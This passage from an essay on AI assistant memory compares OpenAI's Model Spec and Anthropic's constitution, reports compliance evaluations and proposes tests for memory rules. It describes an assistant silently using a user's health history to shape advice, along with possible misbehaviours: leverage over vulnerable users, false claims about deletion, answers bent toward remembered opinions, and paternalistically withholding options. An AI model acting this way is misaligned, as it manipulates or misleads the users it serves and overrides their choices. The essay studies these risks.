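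Several of these rules address what went wrong for the woman. The new section explicitly requires contextual integrity, and gives the example of a user who once told the model she was pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues. The woman's message to the organiser would break the same rule. In another example, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask when the bank details have changed. The same caution would have prevented the assistant from applying a remark about lunch invitations to a conference.

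The career advice is a harder case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the section as telling the model to use context silently or naturally where possible. That suits a vegetarian dinner plan, but silent use kept the woman from questioning the career advice. KIberblick reports that the model must answer fully and accurately if a user asks how it used context, and that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. The woman didn't wonder, because she had forgotten the remark. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, and so give little help with difficult cases. A sentence on job or health advice would be more useful than another obvious example.

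In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

The guidance on reliance is meant to avoid preaching. 日本時事新聞 reports that if a user wants to learn a skill but asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose. It should encourage contact with other people where that fits her goals, and shouldn't replace those relationships. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records a separate August update on how the models should relate to teenagers.

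### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on specific rules. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Something has probably gone wrong, it suggests, if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, or would expect her to be upset when she found out. The woman would very likely be upset to learn why the assistant had suggested a quieter post.

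Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it also cares about the other support in their life. Businesses that build products on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests.

The constitution is less specific about stored information. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes it as offering advice on balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information, so Claude has to work out whether an old remark about panic attacks belongs in career advice. The constitution is clearer about disclosing that Claude is an AI. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes its rule that Claude must never deny this to someone who sincerely wants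 to know.

### Turning the documents into tests

Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) measures the gap with 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the then-current Spec. Another OpenAI model scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

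Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test set doesn't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. The tests also came seven months before the new memory rules. They used simple, text-only cases, so even passing hundreds of them doesn't show what a model would do with a year of someone's remarks.

Testing memory requires accounts with known histories. A researcher could plant facts in them and then check whether the assistant complies with four rules that follow fairly directly from the companies' documents and the failures already found.

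| Rule for the assistant | Test | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully about what it remembers | Ask about each planted fact before and after deleting it, then compare the answers with the provider's records | It denies a fact it later uses, or reports a deletion that never happened |
| Don't raise sensitive details unprompted | Set tasks in which a health detail is essential, useful or irrelevant | The detail appears where it is irrelevant, or reaches another person |
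| Don't use them as leverage | Compare accounts that differ only in one vulnerability, with and without a sponsor | The pressure or the price goes up for the vulnerable user |
| Don't let remembered opinions bend factual answers | Ask the same question with and without a contrary opinion in memory | The answer changes |

Answers vary between attempts, so each test needs many runs. Outsiders could do most of this testing with ordinary accounts, but only the provider, or an auditor it lets in, can compare an assistant's answers with what the provider has stored. Checking loyalty would require still more access, including to the goals the provider set in training and any payments from sponsors.

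### Truthful answers

The model may not know whether the company has erased something. KIberblick reports that the Model Spec forbids the model to claim without a basis that something has been saved, deleted or forgotten. A reply such as "I can't see whether that was erased, but you can check in settings" would comply with this rule.

This duty is hard to call paternalistic, since it gives the user information and takes no option away. Someone could object to a stronger version, in which the assistant volunteers the memories behind every answer, because most people don't want that explanation for something as minor as dinner plans. The assistant could reserve unprompted explanations for sensitive memories and for advice about things like work, health or large purchases. Users who still found these explanations tiresome could turn them off.

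### Sensitive details

The objection is stronger here. A user who has panic attacks and asks for help planning a day of presentations may want the assistant to remember the attacks and leave gaps between sessions. A rule against bringing up the attacks would make her explain them again.

The rule should therefore be a default that she can lift, perhaps by saying "bring up my health when it matters". The Model Spec already works this way in general. According to 日本時事新聞, the Spec gives each principle a level of authority and lets users override many of them, because OpenAI wants to leave people as much discretion as possible. Lifting the default wouldn't permit the assistant to tell anyone else about her health.

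Taken alone, this rule could make the career advice worse. An assistant told not to mention her panic attacks might still use them in its advice, and she would be even less likely to notice. If a memory is too sensitive to mention, the assistant should not silently rely on it either. It could ask, "You once told me something about your health that might bear on this. Should I take it into account?" If she said no, the assistant would have to advise her without using that memory.

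### Leverage

Leverage means using what the assistant knows about a user's fears, loneliness or money troubles to get them to buy, stay or agree. A warning such as "with your history, you'd be taking a risk without this watch" would be leverage if its purpose was to make a sale, but a factual answer to the user's own question about stress tracking would not.

An anti-paternalist can reply that some people want an assistant to use their weaknesses against them. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit may ask it to remind her how ill she felt last winter. But the assistant is then serving a purpose she chose, and she can tell it to stop.

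日本時事新聞 describes a good example of this from OpenAI's document. A user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore her earlier request, and flatly refusing would give that request too much weight. The approved response leaves the decision to her by asking whether this is a deliberate exception or whether she'd like to wait a little before deciding.

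Agreeing to the terms of service shouldn't allow a company to use what its assistant remembers about users as leverage over them for its own benefit or a sponsor's. Users would lose very little from this ban, because anyone who wants advertisements or a sales pitch could still have them, as long as they didn't exploit something like the user's panic attacks.

### Remembered opinions

If a user's school taught her that the Great Wall is visible from space, the assistant should still give the correct answer. It can respect her outlook when choosing which facts to include and how to explain them. For example, a Catholic user may reasonably want the assistant to remember that she is Catholic when she asks about Lent. A user can also ask for an argument from her own point of view. Constantin reports that OpenAI's model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

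The rule is less clear for moral questions, where Bensal and colleagues found the largest changes in answers, because adjusting to a user's values is arguably not always a mistake. A sensible test would start with questions that have checkable answers. For moral questions, it would look for changes the assistant doesn't explain.

### Duties that do limit choice

The charge of paternalism is stronger against duties that can overrule an informed adult, such as Solove's duty to avoid unreasonable risk, which could invalidate a permission that someone sincerely gave. He denies that he wants to bring in "the nanny state through the backdoor". Under his proposal, people could still make bad bargains, as they do when they buy lottery tickets, and the law would step in only where the risk was out of proportion to any benefit. This answers the charge only if regulators keep to that limit, and a cautious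 regulator could decide that remembering anyone's health information is an unreasonable risk.

Assistants can overrule people too. The October Model Spec warns that a model which decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". An assistant would be doing this if it hid the management job from the woman because it thought she would regret taking it, even if it meant well. Duties of loyalty have to rule that out as well, or they would let companies manage people for their own good.

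A strict purpose limit or a ban on remembering some topics also removes an option. Anthropic won't let Claude store a user's immigration status even if she asks. She has to mention it again whenever it matters, but a court order or break-in that exposed the record could do her far more harm. A single company can fairly decline to keep such a record when others might. A law that forbade every assistant to keep it would need a stronger justification, because it would also bind immigrants who understand the danger and would still rather not explain their visas every week.
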